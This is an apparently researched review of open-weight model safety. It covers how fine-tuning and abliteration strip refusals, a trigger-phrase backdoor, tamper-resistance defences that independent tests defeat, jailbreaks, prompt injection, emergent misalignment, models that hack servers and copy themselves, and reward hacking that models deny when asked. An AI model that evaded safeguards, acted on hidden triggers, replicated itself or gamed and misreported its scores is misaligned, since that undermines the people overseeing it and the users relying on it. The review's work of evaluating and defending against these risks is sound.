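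A low refusal rate can exaggerate the danger, because fine-tuning can also damage a model, and a damaged model may agree to everything but give useless answers. When Hossain and colleagues removed their limit on how much ability a model could lose, some models looked very harmful by the usual measure but had lost much of their competence. The results for gpt-oss and Llama 2 70B are more worrying because both models kept their capability scores.

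Those scores come from general tests, and a multiple-choice science test is weak evidence of whether a model answers dangerous questions correctly. To find out, researchers have to remove the refusals and then test the dangerous abilities directly, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss.

### Harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals too

Many people who fine-tune an open-weight model don't intend to make it unsafe, but Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that even harmless training can weaken a model's refusals. After training on ordinary instructions, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave fully harmful answers to 24 to 32% of harmful test requests, up from about 5%. Llama 2 7B Chat went from under 1% to between 12 and 19%.

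The researchers offer two explanations. The model may partly forget its safety training when it learns something new, as neural networks often do. Or being helpful may conflict with refusing, so that training a model to follow instructions, even harmless ones, makes it more likely to follow any instruction. Safety weakened more for some kinds of request than others, with those about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning consistently among the worst affected.

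These effects are much smaller than those of deliberate removal, and a firm that tests its model afterwards can notice them. But a firm that trusts the original developer's safety results may not think to test again. A school that adapts a model for tutoring, for example, could end up with one that refuses fewer harmful requests than the model it downloaded.

Testing does not always reveal deliberate changes either. In another experiment, Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests only when they contained a secret phrase. In ordinary tests, the altered model gave fully harmful answers 4% of the time, compared with 2% for the original. When the phrase was included, the rate rose to 63%. Someone could publish a model like this as a harmless adaptation, and a standard safety test would not find the problem.

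### Removing refusals is not the same as adding skill

Removing refusals gives a user access only to abilities the model already has. A model that can't design a working exploit still can't after it stops refusing. Adding that ability requires training the model on suitable material, which is hard to collect for the most dangerous subjects. OpenAI notes that assembling some of its own biology training data took more expertise than a novice is likely to have.

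Almost anyone can download a model with its refusals removed, but adding a dangerous skill takes money and specialists, and a group that has both may already be dangerous without AI. When OpenAI tried to measure the worst that someone could do with gpt-oss, it assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of over a million dollars. The only limit it assumed was that the attacker could not build a model of similar quality from scratch.

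### What OpenAI got out of gpt-oss

Fine-tuning greatly raised some of gpt-oss's biology scores. The released model scored zero on a set of long-form questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer them, while the fine-tuned version scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. OpenAI attributes most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and to web browsing, so much of the apparent gain in skill came from knowledge that the model or the web already contained.

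The altered model was weaker at laboratory work, doing worse than experts at finding mistakes in experimental procedures even though OpenAI had trained it specifically for this. A novice trying to make a pathogen would probably need help with failed experiments, and a model that writes good essays may not be able to provide it.

OpenAI compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with a version of its closed model o3 whose refusals it had removed. Gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On four further tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, the two models did about equally well on average, so gpt-oss came slightly closer to o3 on those tests than on OpenAI's own.

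OpenAI had also tried to limit what gpt-oss knew by cutting several biology-related parts of its training data roughly in half. This had no visible effect. The model did as well in biology as OpenAI's o4-mini, which had similar general abilities and whose biology data had not been cut this way.

Fine-tuning had very little effect on gpt-oss in cyber security. The original model refused none of OpenAI's hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Training on hacking challenges raised its score on professional-level ones by less than the margin of error, and it still scored below o3. OpenAI estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching published code for flaws might accept that many attempts, but hundreds of failures on a live network would attract attention.

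OpenAI also tested models on five simulated networks, and none of them, including o3, succeeded without hints. Most of the model's failures came from wasting time on slow commands, using its tools incorrectly and giving up on promising approaches, and had little to do with hacking knowledge. It had already been trained extensively to carry out tasks on its own, and more practice on hacking challenges did not correct these habits.

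OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group reviewed the results and concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach OpenAI's "High" level in biology, chemistry or cyber security. A model reaches that level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI released gpt-oss after also finding that other open-weight models already scored about as well on most of the biology tests.

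The comparison with other open-weight models probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous than it was, because OpenAI did not fine-tune the others. But OpenAI may also have missed some of what gpt-oss could do, because it had relatively little training data, used fairly simple software around the model and did not try to restore the biology data it had cut.

### Do the results apply to stronger models?

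OpenAI's finding that refusals are easy to remove almost certainly applies to today's open-weight models. OpenAI also concluded that the altered model was not very dangerous, but that conclusion does not carry over, because it was based on the abilities of one model in August 2025 and open-weight models have improved a great deal since then.

CAISI estimated that GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall in June 2026 as GPT-5.2, which came out eight months after o3. Without hints, the fine-tuned gpt-oss failed on every simulated network, while Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack in one of its ten runs on AISI's cyber range. The networks were different, so the scores are not directly comparable, but the gpt-oss study does not show that Kimi K3 is safe to release.

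Biology is less certain, because OpenAI's tests showed a weakness in practical laboratory work that may persist even as general scores improve. Still, when OpenAI released gpt-oss, it was already treating ChatGPT Agent, a closed model released in July 2025, as High in biology and chemistry. If open-weight models lag by four to eight months in biology, as they do in general, one would have matched ChatGPT Agent by about March 2026. Showing what that model could do without its refusals would then take a new study like OpenAI's.

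The finding that extra training adds little in cyber security is the least likely to carry over to newer open-weight models. Poor planning and clumsy use of tools held gpt-oss back, and newer models are much better at both, so training them on hacking tasks may achieve more. GLM-5.3 gained much of its exploit-building ability from further training. But its developer, Z.ai, is large and trained it on many kinds of task, so a criminal group might not manage the same.

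OpenAI's argument from comparison also gets weaker each time a developer uses it. A developer can truthfully say that its new model is only slightly more dangerous than the open-weight models already available. But if ten developers in a row each release a model 3% more capable than the last, the final model is about a third more capable than the one they started from. OpenAI warns that a series of releases could reach High or even Critical, its highest level, without a clear jump in any one release. It also expects that small open-weight models may reach High if AI keeps improving at a similar pace.

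### Government tests met few refusals

Evaluators of recent open-weight models have hardly needed to remove safeguards, at least in cyber security. AISI describes its July 2026 tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro as "largely unimpeded by safeguards". DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, usually one that involved working out how a program functions without its source code, but AISI got past these refusals by trying again a few times.

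CAISI tested GLM-5.2's refusals separately and found that they depended heavily on how openly malicious a request was. The model refused most of 30 requests that stated a harmful or unauthorised purpose. Even with the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks, it still refused most of them, and its answers often contained less relevant detail than they did without the jailbreak. But it refused none of ten exploit-building tasks that stated no malicious purpose.

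Refusal training can't easily separate legitimate requests for exploits from malicious ones, because security professionals build exploits to prove that a flaw is serious, and a criminal can ask for the same work in the same words. A model that refused all such requests would be of little use to defenders. A closed developer can partly get around this by checking who the customer is, but an open-weight model's refusals can depend only on the request itself.

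In the joint AISI and CAISI assessment of Kimi K3, the model's safeguards similarly did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The article also confirms that Moonshot has since published the weights.

In biology, GLM-5.2 was more cautious than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but it answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than the American models. CAISI ran the American models with the safeguards ordinary customers face, so the comparison reflects their classifiers as well as their refusal training. CAISI did not test a version of GLM-5.2 with the refusals removed, and it calls its results a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

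GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks that SaferAI, a non-profit, gave it, and none of the biology tasks that could serve good or bad purposes, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not complete the cyber test on it. The CAISI questions that GLM-5.2 mostly refused were openly malicious, so the two evaluators' results need not conflict.

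Fine-tuning therefore probably matters more for misuse in biology than in cyber security. AISI's and CAISI's cyber scores already show roughly what an attacker could get from GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, since the models seldom refused the tasks. Biology scores from a model that still refuses some questions may understate what it could do after fine-tuning, as they did for gpt-oss.

Closed models' safeguards fail too. The Next Web reports that the non-profit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer almost any harmful request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. These jailbreaks require no fine-tuning, but xAI and Google can block each one once they learn of it.

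## Can safeguards be built to survive after the weights are released?

Evidence so far suggests that safeguards can only partly survive the release of a model's weights. Some researchers train a model so that later fine-tuning fails to undo its safeguards, but these defences have mostly failed when other teams tested them. Others keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data, so that fine-tuning has little to bring back. This approach has held up much better in biology, although a user can still give the model the missing information.

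### Training a model to resist fine-tuning

Fine-tuning removes refusals easily because the model still has the knowledge behind them. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to build a safeguard that an attacker could not train away. Their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), makes practice attacks part of the model's own training:

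1. Give the model an ordinary safeguard. For dangerous knowledge, this means training the model until text on the subject produces only random patterns inside it.
2. Fine-tune a copy for 64 steps, as an attacker would. A step is one update of the weights.
3. Measure how much of the dangerous ability the copy has regained.
4. Change the original weights so that the same attack would regain less, while keeping the model's behaviour on harmless text as it was.

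TAR repeats the last three steps up to 750 times with different attacks. It is looking for the weights θ that minimise

λ₁ · E[*L*₁(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · *L*₂(θ)

attack(θ) is the weights after a practice attack, and E is the average over attacks. *L*₁ is small if the attacked copy is still safe, and *L*₂ is small if the original is still useful. The two λs set how much usefulness the developer will give up for safety.

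The choice of *L*₁ matters a lot. An earlier method rewarded the model when the attacker's training went badly, but the model learned to make the first few steps go very badly, after which the attacker recovered. For dangerous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues instead rewarded the model for staying as uncertain as possible about the dangerous text, and the uncertainty lasted to the end of their practice attacks.

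The TAR test used Llama 3 8B and WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on expert knowledge that is related to weapons but not itself dangerous. Guessing scores 25%. The post-attack scores in the table are averages over 24 to 26 fine-tuning attacks, which ran for 500 steps by default.

| Field | No defence | TAR, before attacks | TAR, after attacks | Other subjects, without and with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
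| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3%, 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2%, 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2%, 60.7% |

These results are impressive if they hold. An older method of removing knowledge also lowered the biosecurity score to about 31%, but the same attacks raised it back to 65%. However, TAR also lowered scores on unrelated subjects by almost 11 percentage points, and it was much less effective at preserving refusals than at keeping knowledge suppressed. After fine-tuning attacks, the TAR model complied with 64% of harmful requests, compared with 73% for a model with ordinary refusal training.

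### What other teams found

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) retested TAR in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, using its developers' code and published model. At the time, the developers claimed that TAR could resist up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues ran three attacks that had failed or only partly worked in the original tests, five times each, with the training examples in a different random order each time. The best run of each attack raised the biosecurity score above 60%, close to the undefended model's score. The current version of the TAR paper claims resistance to hundreds of steps.

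RepNoise, a defence that scrambles a model's internal representations of harmful material, did no better. Its developers had reported that the model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on 10,000 harmful examples. The re-test used three learning rates, which set the size of each update during fine-tuning. At two of them, the worst of five runs left the model about as harmful as Llama 2 with no defence.

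TamperBench, a benchmark by Hossain and colleagues, covers more defences. Its nine attacks include fine-tuning on harmful examples, on harmless examples and in other languages, and one that changes the model's internal state without changing its weights. For each pairing of a model and an attack, the researchers tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general benchmark by no more than 10%. Another model rated the answers from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully harmful).

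Seven defences were applied to each of three models with about 8 billion weights. Without a defence, Llama 3 8B Instruct averaged 0.85 after the malicious attacks.

Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested some of the same defences and a few others. They fine-tuned defended versions of Llama 3.1 8B and measured what share of harmful requests the models then answered. The undefended model answered 77%.

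| Defence | TamperBench | Harmful requests answered after fine-tuning, in Kuo and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|
| TAR | 0.79 instead of 0.85 on one model, no effect on the other two | 50% |
| Booster | Within 0.04 of no defence on two models | 72% |
| CRL | Within 0.04 of no defence on two models | Not tested |
| RSN-Tune | Within 0.04 of no defence on two models | Not tested |
| SDD | Within 0.04 of no defence on two models | Not tested |
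| CTRL | 0.70 or more on the Llama models, which lost most of their general ability | Not tested |
| T-Vaccine | 0.70 or more on the Llama models, which lost most of their general ability | Not tested |
| Vaccine | Not tested | 57% |
| SEAM | Not tested | 73% |
| RepNoise | Not tested | 76% |

TAR performs best in both sets of tests, but it still fails on most attacks and is one of the safeguards that damage the model most. Hossain and colleagues found that the version TAR's developers published scored about 18% on a general benchmark, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Part of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers.

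Some of the defences help against a weak attack. Hossain and colleagues tuned Booster's settings against an attack limited to 64 steps, with harmful examples making up only 2% of the data. This cut the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, but only to 0.41 on Llama 3 8B. So a defence like Booster might keep a company from weakening its model's refusals by accident. Against the full-strength attack, the score was at least 0.82 whatever the settings.

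In a small additional experiment with no special defences, the larger model was not harder to alter. The same kind of harmful fine-tuning took Llama 3 70B to 0.93 and the 8B version to 0.83.

### Attacks without any training

An attacker can also remove a model's refusals without fine-tuning it, by deleting from the weights the internal direction that refusals depend on. Kuo and colleagues also tested this edit, known as abliteration, on SEAM, a defence that ties harmful and harmless learning together so that training the model towards harmful answers also ruins its general ability. Abliteration involves no such training, so it doesn't trigger this damage. The share of harmful requests that the SEAM model answered rose from 2% to 73% on one test set and from 1% to 93% on another.

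The way those figures were counted somewhat favors the attacker, because Kuo and colleagues made 96 versions of the edit and counted a request as answered if any one of them produced a harmful answer. With only ten versions, chosen in advance on separate requests, they still got harmful answers to 70% of the requests in the first test set. An even simpler attack, writing the opening words of the answer for the model, had little effect on models of this size.

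The results for TAR are harder to interpret. On the same test set and base model, abliteration got harmful answers to 26% of requests in one of Kuo and colleagues' experiments and 83% in another. The two experiments must have differed in how they trained or attacked the model. TAR probably does make abliteration less effective, but it is unclear by how much.

A developer can also include simulated abliteration in the training. When Kuo and colleagues did this to an otherwise undefended model, abliteration's success rate fell from 99% to 65%, but fine-tuning worked as well as before. When they combined it with TAR, fine-tuning succeeded on 43% of requests and abliteration on 67%. This is progress, but someone who wants harmful answers would still get most of them. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that resistance to fine-tuning is too narrow a goal, because people who run a model themselves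 can manipulate its prompts or internal states using far fewer resources.

### Why claimed and measured resistance differ so much

The review of open problems by Casper and colleagues found the same pattern across the field. According to Hossain and colleagues' summary of the review, developers often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but in tests by other people the best defences withstand several hundred.

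One reason is that an attacker needs to succeed only once. Suppose an attack works in a fraction *q* of runs, depending on the random order of the examples. The chance that at least one of *n* runs works is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If *q*, the chance that one run of the attack succeeds, is 0.2, a developer who tests the attack once will probably see it fail, but an attacker who runs it ten times has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. The original code for RepNoise kept the examples in a fixed order, so repeating a test gave the same result every time.

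Averages hide the problem in a similar way. TAR's developers originally reported its mean score against 28 attacks, but Qi and colleagues point out that 20 of them were the same kind of fine-tuning on the same data with different settings. Only two used LoRA, an add-on method that takes less compute, and both largely defeated TAR, as its developers reported. Those two results hardly moved the average, even though a real attacker would use LoRA.

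Developers also tend to test a defence against the attacks they had in mind when they built it. Qi and colleagues found that in some failed attacks on TAR, the first few updates to the weights were enormous, which probably wrecked the model before it could learn anything. When they made the first updates smaller, the attack worked reliably. TAR seems to have a version of the weakness its developers had tried to avoid, since much of its resistance was confined to the first few training steps.

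A low score on a test of dangerous knowledge doesn't prove that a model has lost the knowledge. An early version of the TAR model scored no better than guessing on biosecurity questions in the standard format. When Qi and colleagues asked the same questions in a chat format and read its full answers, it scored over 45%. That result alone is weak evidence, because always picking the longest answer on this test scores 46%. But Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned a later version on ordinary text that it was never supposed to forget, and its biosecurity score largely recovered. The harmless text can't have taught it the answers, so it must still have had them.

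Several of the defences in TamperBench were built to withstand weaker attacks than the ones Hossain and colleagues used. Their developers' claims may have been correct for the weaker attacks, but it would be a mistake to read them as covering every attacker.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

If a model retains dangerous knowledge no matter how hard its developer tries to suppress it, the obvious alternative is to keep the model from learning it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens of text. They trained some models on all the text and others on a version from which they had filtered out material related to biological threats.

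Their filter starts with a list of suspicious terms that a language model compiled from about 24,000 scientific documents. Any document with at least two of the terms goes to a small classifier, which judges from the content whether to remove it. Over 90% of documents never reach the classifier, so filtering adds less than 1% to the computing needed for training. The strictest version skips the classifier and removes every document with at least two of the terms, which was 8 to 9% of all documents.

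The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. They did no better than chance on biosecurity questions that required them to rate each possible answer without seeing the others.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text on biological threats. The models' scores stayed low. Defences added after training had withstood less than a tenth as much fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on unrelated text, the test that TAR and RepNoise failed, didn't raise the filtered models' scores either.

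In absolute terms, 10,000 steps is not a lot. The attack took 17 hours on two processors and used less than a thousandth as much text as the original training. O'Brien and colleagues admit that anyone who can do 100 steps can almost certainly do thousands. They think finding good training material would be harder for an attacker. The WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to put together. That difficulty would stop most individuals, but perhaps not a government or a rich and patient group.

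The more serious weakness is that a filtered model can still use information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant summary with each question. Adding circuit breaking, a defence that disrupts the model's processing of harmful text, prevented this. However, none of the defences survived when the researchers combined supplied documents with fine-tuning.

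How much this matters depends on what the user can find. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can find the right documents could simply read them, so the model may add little. That is less reassuring for a novice, who may not understand a technical paper without help. A model trained without material on the subject but good at general biology could still explain the paper, and stronger models would presumably explain it better than these small ones.

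OpenAI cut parts of gpt-oss's biology data roughly in half and saw no effect, which seems to contradict these results. The most likely explanation is that removing half is not enough. Useful facts tend to appear in many documents, and a large model can learn them from the copies that remain. *Deep Ignorance* used a much stricter filter on much weaker models, and these two cases don't show how strict a filter a frontier model would need.

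O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false information about biological threats to the training data, hoping to make the truth harder to learn. This didn't help much and often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect the fake documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

### Why filtering suits biology better than cyber security

Filtering seems to work best for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the training documents. When other researchers filtered out toxic language and similar material, their models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because a model doesn't need any particular fact to be rude or to comply with a harmful request. But a model can't work out from everyday writing how to make a virus spread more easily.

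Cyber skills probably fall somewhere between these two cases, though O'Brien and colleagues tested only biology, so this is an argument and not a finding. A developer could filter out collections of exploits and articles about attacks. But finding flaws in software mostly takes the skills of a good programmer, such as reading unfamiliar code and working out why a program crashes. A filter strict enough to remove those skills would leave a model that few people wanted, since programming is one of the main uses of these models.

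Models also learn cyber skills after the main training, through trial and error on many kinds of task, as GLM-5.3 did. Filtering the original training text does not prevent this.

Supplied documents are also a bigger problem in cybersecurity. GLM-5.3 built working attacks on Firefox from security fixes that Mozilla had already published. In such a case, the dangerous information is in the code given to the model, so no filter can remove it beforehand.

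TAR reduced the model's general ability less when applied to cybersecurity than when applied to biosecurity. The researchers measured general ability with multiple-choice questions on other subjects. They did not test whether the model could still write programs, which is the ability most at risk, so the results don't show that cybersecurity safeguards do less damage overall.

### What would justify calling a safeguard durable?

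Makers of safes handle a similar problem by stating exactly what a safe can withstand. As Qi and colleagues explain, a safe with the American TL-15 rating can hold out for 15 minutes against an expert with a limited set of common tools. A claim about a model could likewise specify the kinds of attack, the amount of computing and data used, and how much general ability the model must lose for an attack to count as a failure.

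The evidence should come mainly from people who did not build the defence, because the claims in the review by Casper and colleagues were so far from the independent results. These testers need to study how the defence works and design attacks specifically for it. They should repeat each attack several times and report the worst result as well as the average. Their tests should include attacks that need no training and attacks that combine fine-tuning with supplied documents. If the developer claims to have removed some knowledge, the testers should also check whether harmless fine-tuning brings it back.

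None of the defences in TamperBench meets this standard for a determined attacker. Data filtering comes closest. It passed the harmless fine-tuning test, and O'Brien and colleagues attacked it for longer than defences were attacked in the earlier studies they used for comparison. But the figure of 10,000 steps comes from the developers themselves, and earlier figures of this kind have fallen when others checked them. TamperBench could be used on filtered models, but Hossain and colleagues tested only defences that rely on refusals. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were also small and not trained to chat or use tools, so a claim about them would not extend to a model like Kimi K3.

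A rating would also have to indicate useful protection in practice. At the speed of O'Brien and colleagues' attack, 500 steps on a model of that size take less than an hour, so a safeguard that fails after 500 steps would stop only people who give up within that time.

### A safeguard works only where developers adopt it

Even a perfect method would protect only the models that had it. Developers have to filter training data before the main training, so they can't add this protection to a model that is already out, and the unfiltered models that people have downloaded will remain in use. A user who can't get information about viruses from a new model can go back to an older one or switch to a competitor's.

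Developers have little reason to adopt a safeguard that makes their models worse. An open-weight developer that used TAR would fall well behind its rivals on benchmarks. Filtering is a much easier choice because it costs little and seems to do little harm to performance outside biology, but a company whose customers include biologists may still decide against it. Many developers may not know how much they need such safeguards. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no public sign that leading open-weight developers were thoroughly testing what their models could do with the safeguards removed. OpenAI tested this for gpt-oss soon afterwards.

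For a plan that relies on the leading developer, the lag that matters is therefore that of the best open-weight model without a durable safeguard. If Moonshot had given Kimi K3.1 Pro a perfect safeguard and Amazon had given Ergo none, Moonshot's safeguard would have given defenders at most 84 more days, the gap between the two models on Raschka's count. They would have gained fewer days if any unprotected model came between the two.

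## Do open-weight models raise the risk of misaligned AI, or only of misuse?

Open-weight models mainly raise the risk of misuse. They probably also raise the risk of misalignment, but the evidence for that is weaker, and the most serious known cases in 2026 of AI agents acting against their developers' wishes involved closed models.

Removing a model's refusals makes it more obedient to whoever is running it, which is different from giving it harmful aims of its own. The usual argument against open weights misses this distinction. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the release of highly cyber-capable weights as a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", and the evidence on lost refusals supports little more than that. Misalignment would need another cause. Someone might give the model harmful goals on purpose, fine-tuning might change its behaviour more than anyone intended,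 or its developer might release it with poor alignment to begin with.

Experiments show that refusals and other behaviour can change separately. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets chosen to make them misbehave. On average, the refusal rates of two versions of Google's Gemma 3 rose by 2.5 and 3.8 percentage points, but both versions behaved considerably worse on tests of deception, hostility to humans and other faults.

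It is less clear whether removing refusals can itself cause wider misbehaviour. People often remove them by training a model on harmful answers, and Domingues and colleagues note that harmful content is one kind of training data that has had broad effects. Someone who only wants an obedient model might therefore get one that also misbehaves in ways they didn't ask for.

### Giving a model harmful goals on purpose

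Anyone who holds a model's weights can instruct or train it to pursue a harmful goal. This starts as misuse, because a person intends the harm. It becomes a control problem if the model keeps pursuing the goal after that person has lost interest or can no longer stop it.

Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, tested one ability such a system would need. They told models to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and set up a working copy of a model there. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, which runs on a single data-centre processor, succeeded in 16 of the 48 runs in which it did not refuse. The larger Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9 of 47. In a separate trial, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, without anyone intervening after the first instruction.

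The servers were easy targets, each with one planted flaw and no defences. The researchers had also told the models to copy themselves, so the experiment shows what the models can do but is only weak evidence of what they would do unprompted. Refusal training made Qwen3.5-122B refuse in 77 of its 124 runs, but someone who wanted to release a self-copying system could remove those refusals beforehand.

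Open weights also make this kind of spread easier because an open-weight model can copy itself from the machine it runs on. Some of the agents instead downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, after working out for themselves that the model was available there. Claude Opus 4.6 did better than any open-weight model, succeeding in 81% of the runs it did not refuse, but it had to install a copy of Qwen because it had no access to its own weights.

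### When narrow training has broad effects

Fine-tuning can also make a model misbehave in ways that nobody intended. Jan Betley and colleagues first reported this effect, which they named emergent misalignment, in 2025. They trained models on 6,000 ordinary programming requests answered with insecure code. Nothing in the examples mentioned the security flaws or expressed any wish to do harm. The researchers then asked the models eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming. Some answers recommended violence as a way to make money quickly or argued for wiping out humanity.

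Another AI model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and, to exclude nonsense, at least 50 for coherence. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) repeated the experiment on the same open-weight model and then varied the data and the training method.

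| Model | Training data and method | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (closed) | Insecure code | About 20% |
| GPT-4.1 (closed) | Insecure code | About 50% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B (open-weight), Betley and colleagues | Insecure code, LoRA | 4.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, Drake and Eberstadt | Insecure code, LoRA | 6.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B (open-weight) | Insecure code, LoRA | 3.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Insecure code, all weights trained | 0.3% |
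| Qwen2.5 | Bad medical advice, all weights trained | About 24% |

The last three rates are shares of all answers, so they are slightly lower than they would be as shares of only the coherent answers, which is how the first four are calculated.

Emergent misalignment does not depend on open weights, since closed models had the highest rates of it after fine-tuning on insecure code. But a company that offers fine-tuning on its own servers can at least test and withdraw the models its customers make. LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the model, takes less compute than training all the weights, and it had a much larger effect in Drake and Eberstadt's experiment with insecure code.

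Newer models may be less susceptible. Domingues and colleagues measured eight kinds of misbehaviour with 3,202 test items and excluded items on the subject of the training data, since a model trained on bad medical advice will obviously give more of it. If a model misbehaves at a rate *r* before training and *r′* afterwards, they measure the shift as

Δ = (*r′* − *r*) / (1 − *r*)

A rise from 20% to 60%, for example, gives 0.5, because the rate has gone halfway from 20% to the maximum of 100%. The average shift was largest for Mistral's Ministral-3-14B, at 0.565, and smallest for the two most recent models, Gemma 4 (0.079) and Qwen3.8-27B (0.001). It had no clear relationship with model size. Models trained on the same requests with good answers barely changed, so the bad answers must have caused most of the shift.

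Qwen3.8's near-zero result may come from its unusual design and from LoRA leaving parts of 48 of its 64 layers untouched, rather than from better alignment. Ministral's high score may partly reflect lost ability, since it also did almost seven percentage points worse on general tests. Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once on each set of data, so nobody yet knows how much the results vary between runs.

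The original eight questions can miss changes in a model's behaviour. Across the eight models, training on insecure code produced a score of 0.00 on those questions but a shift of 0.18 towards discrimination. A company that adapts a model and checks it with a short questionnaire could wrongly conclude that nothing has changed. Domingues and colleagues also cite work showing that some attempted fixes only hide the misbehaviour until a particular context triggers it.

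### Does such a model have aims?

Researchers disagree about whether emergent misalignment resembles a change of character. Drake and Eberstadt found a direction in Qwen2.5's internal representations that corresponds to a misaligned persona. Suppressing it in one version of the model cut the rate of misaligned answers from 21% to 10%. Adding it to another version had a small effect, raising the rate to 2.8%, compared with 1.1% for random directions.

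In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation from the training data. They took 822 prompts that a model could plausibly answer harmfully and measured how close each was to the training examples in the original model's internal representations. The further away a prompt was, the less harmful the trained model's answer tended to be (average correlation −0.73). Rewriting the training data in another format, such as turning medical advice into code with the same content, cut the rate of misaligned answers by about half on average.

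Li and colleagues' result counts against the more alarming interpretation, because a model that had adopted a general aim of harming people should behave badly on distant subjects too. The result doesn't settle the question, partly because their AI judge agreed only moderately with human ratings. More importantly, the three studies score a model's answers to prompts. None of them tests whether a model that writes in favour of human extinction in a chat would work towards it over thousands of steps.

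Whatever the explanation, the problem is hard to fix. Drake and Eberstadt eliminated the effect of insecure code with inoculation prompting, which changes the prompts used during training. But when they trained a model on bad medical advice while steering it away from the misaligned persona, misaligned answers rose from about 24% to about 50%. A company could therefore make its model worse while trying to protect it.

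### Models released with weaker alignment

A developer can also publish a model that is poorly aligned before anyone modifies it. In December 2026, Gray Swan (2026), a security company founded by Carnegie Mellon University researchers, launched a public tracker with 17 AI safety benchmarks. One measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a weakness in how its work is scored instead of doing the task properly.

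Reward hacking is a mild form of misalignment when the model can tell that its user wants something else. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that cheated on tasks but disavowed cheating when asked, which suggests that they had not simply misunderstood the request.

The best models on Gray Swan's test, all from OpenAI and Anthropic, cheated between 0.7% and 9.5% of the time. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, according to iAfrica's summary of a TechCrunch report. But two closed models did even worse, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated 50.9% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. The results therefore depend at least as much on the developer as on whether the weights are open.

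Open-weight models did clearly worse on prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads while working for someone else. At least one of 15 attacks succeeded against Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time, compared with 94.3% for Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. If the attacks were independent, each would have had about a 17% chance of working on Nemotron and a 7% chance on Kimi. A hijacked model acts against its user's wishes, but the harmful aim comes from the attacker, so this is closer to misuse than to misalignment.

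Gray Swan funds its own public evaluations, though it also does private work for AI developers and built 12 of the benchmarks with Nvidia. Nvidia's poor result on prompt injection is mildly reassuring that the partnership didn't bias the results. A bigger risk is treating a low score as a general measure of honesty. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of one set of programming tasks. Anthropic's later models may have improved a lot, or Gray Swan's 25 scenarios may offer fewer incentives to be dishonest.

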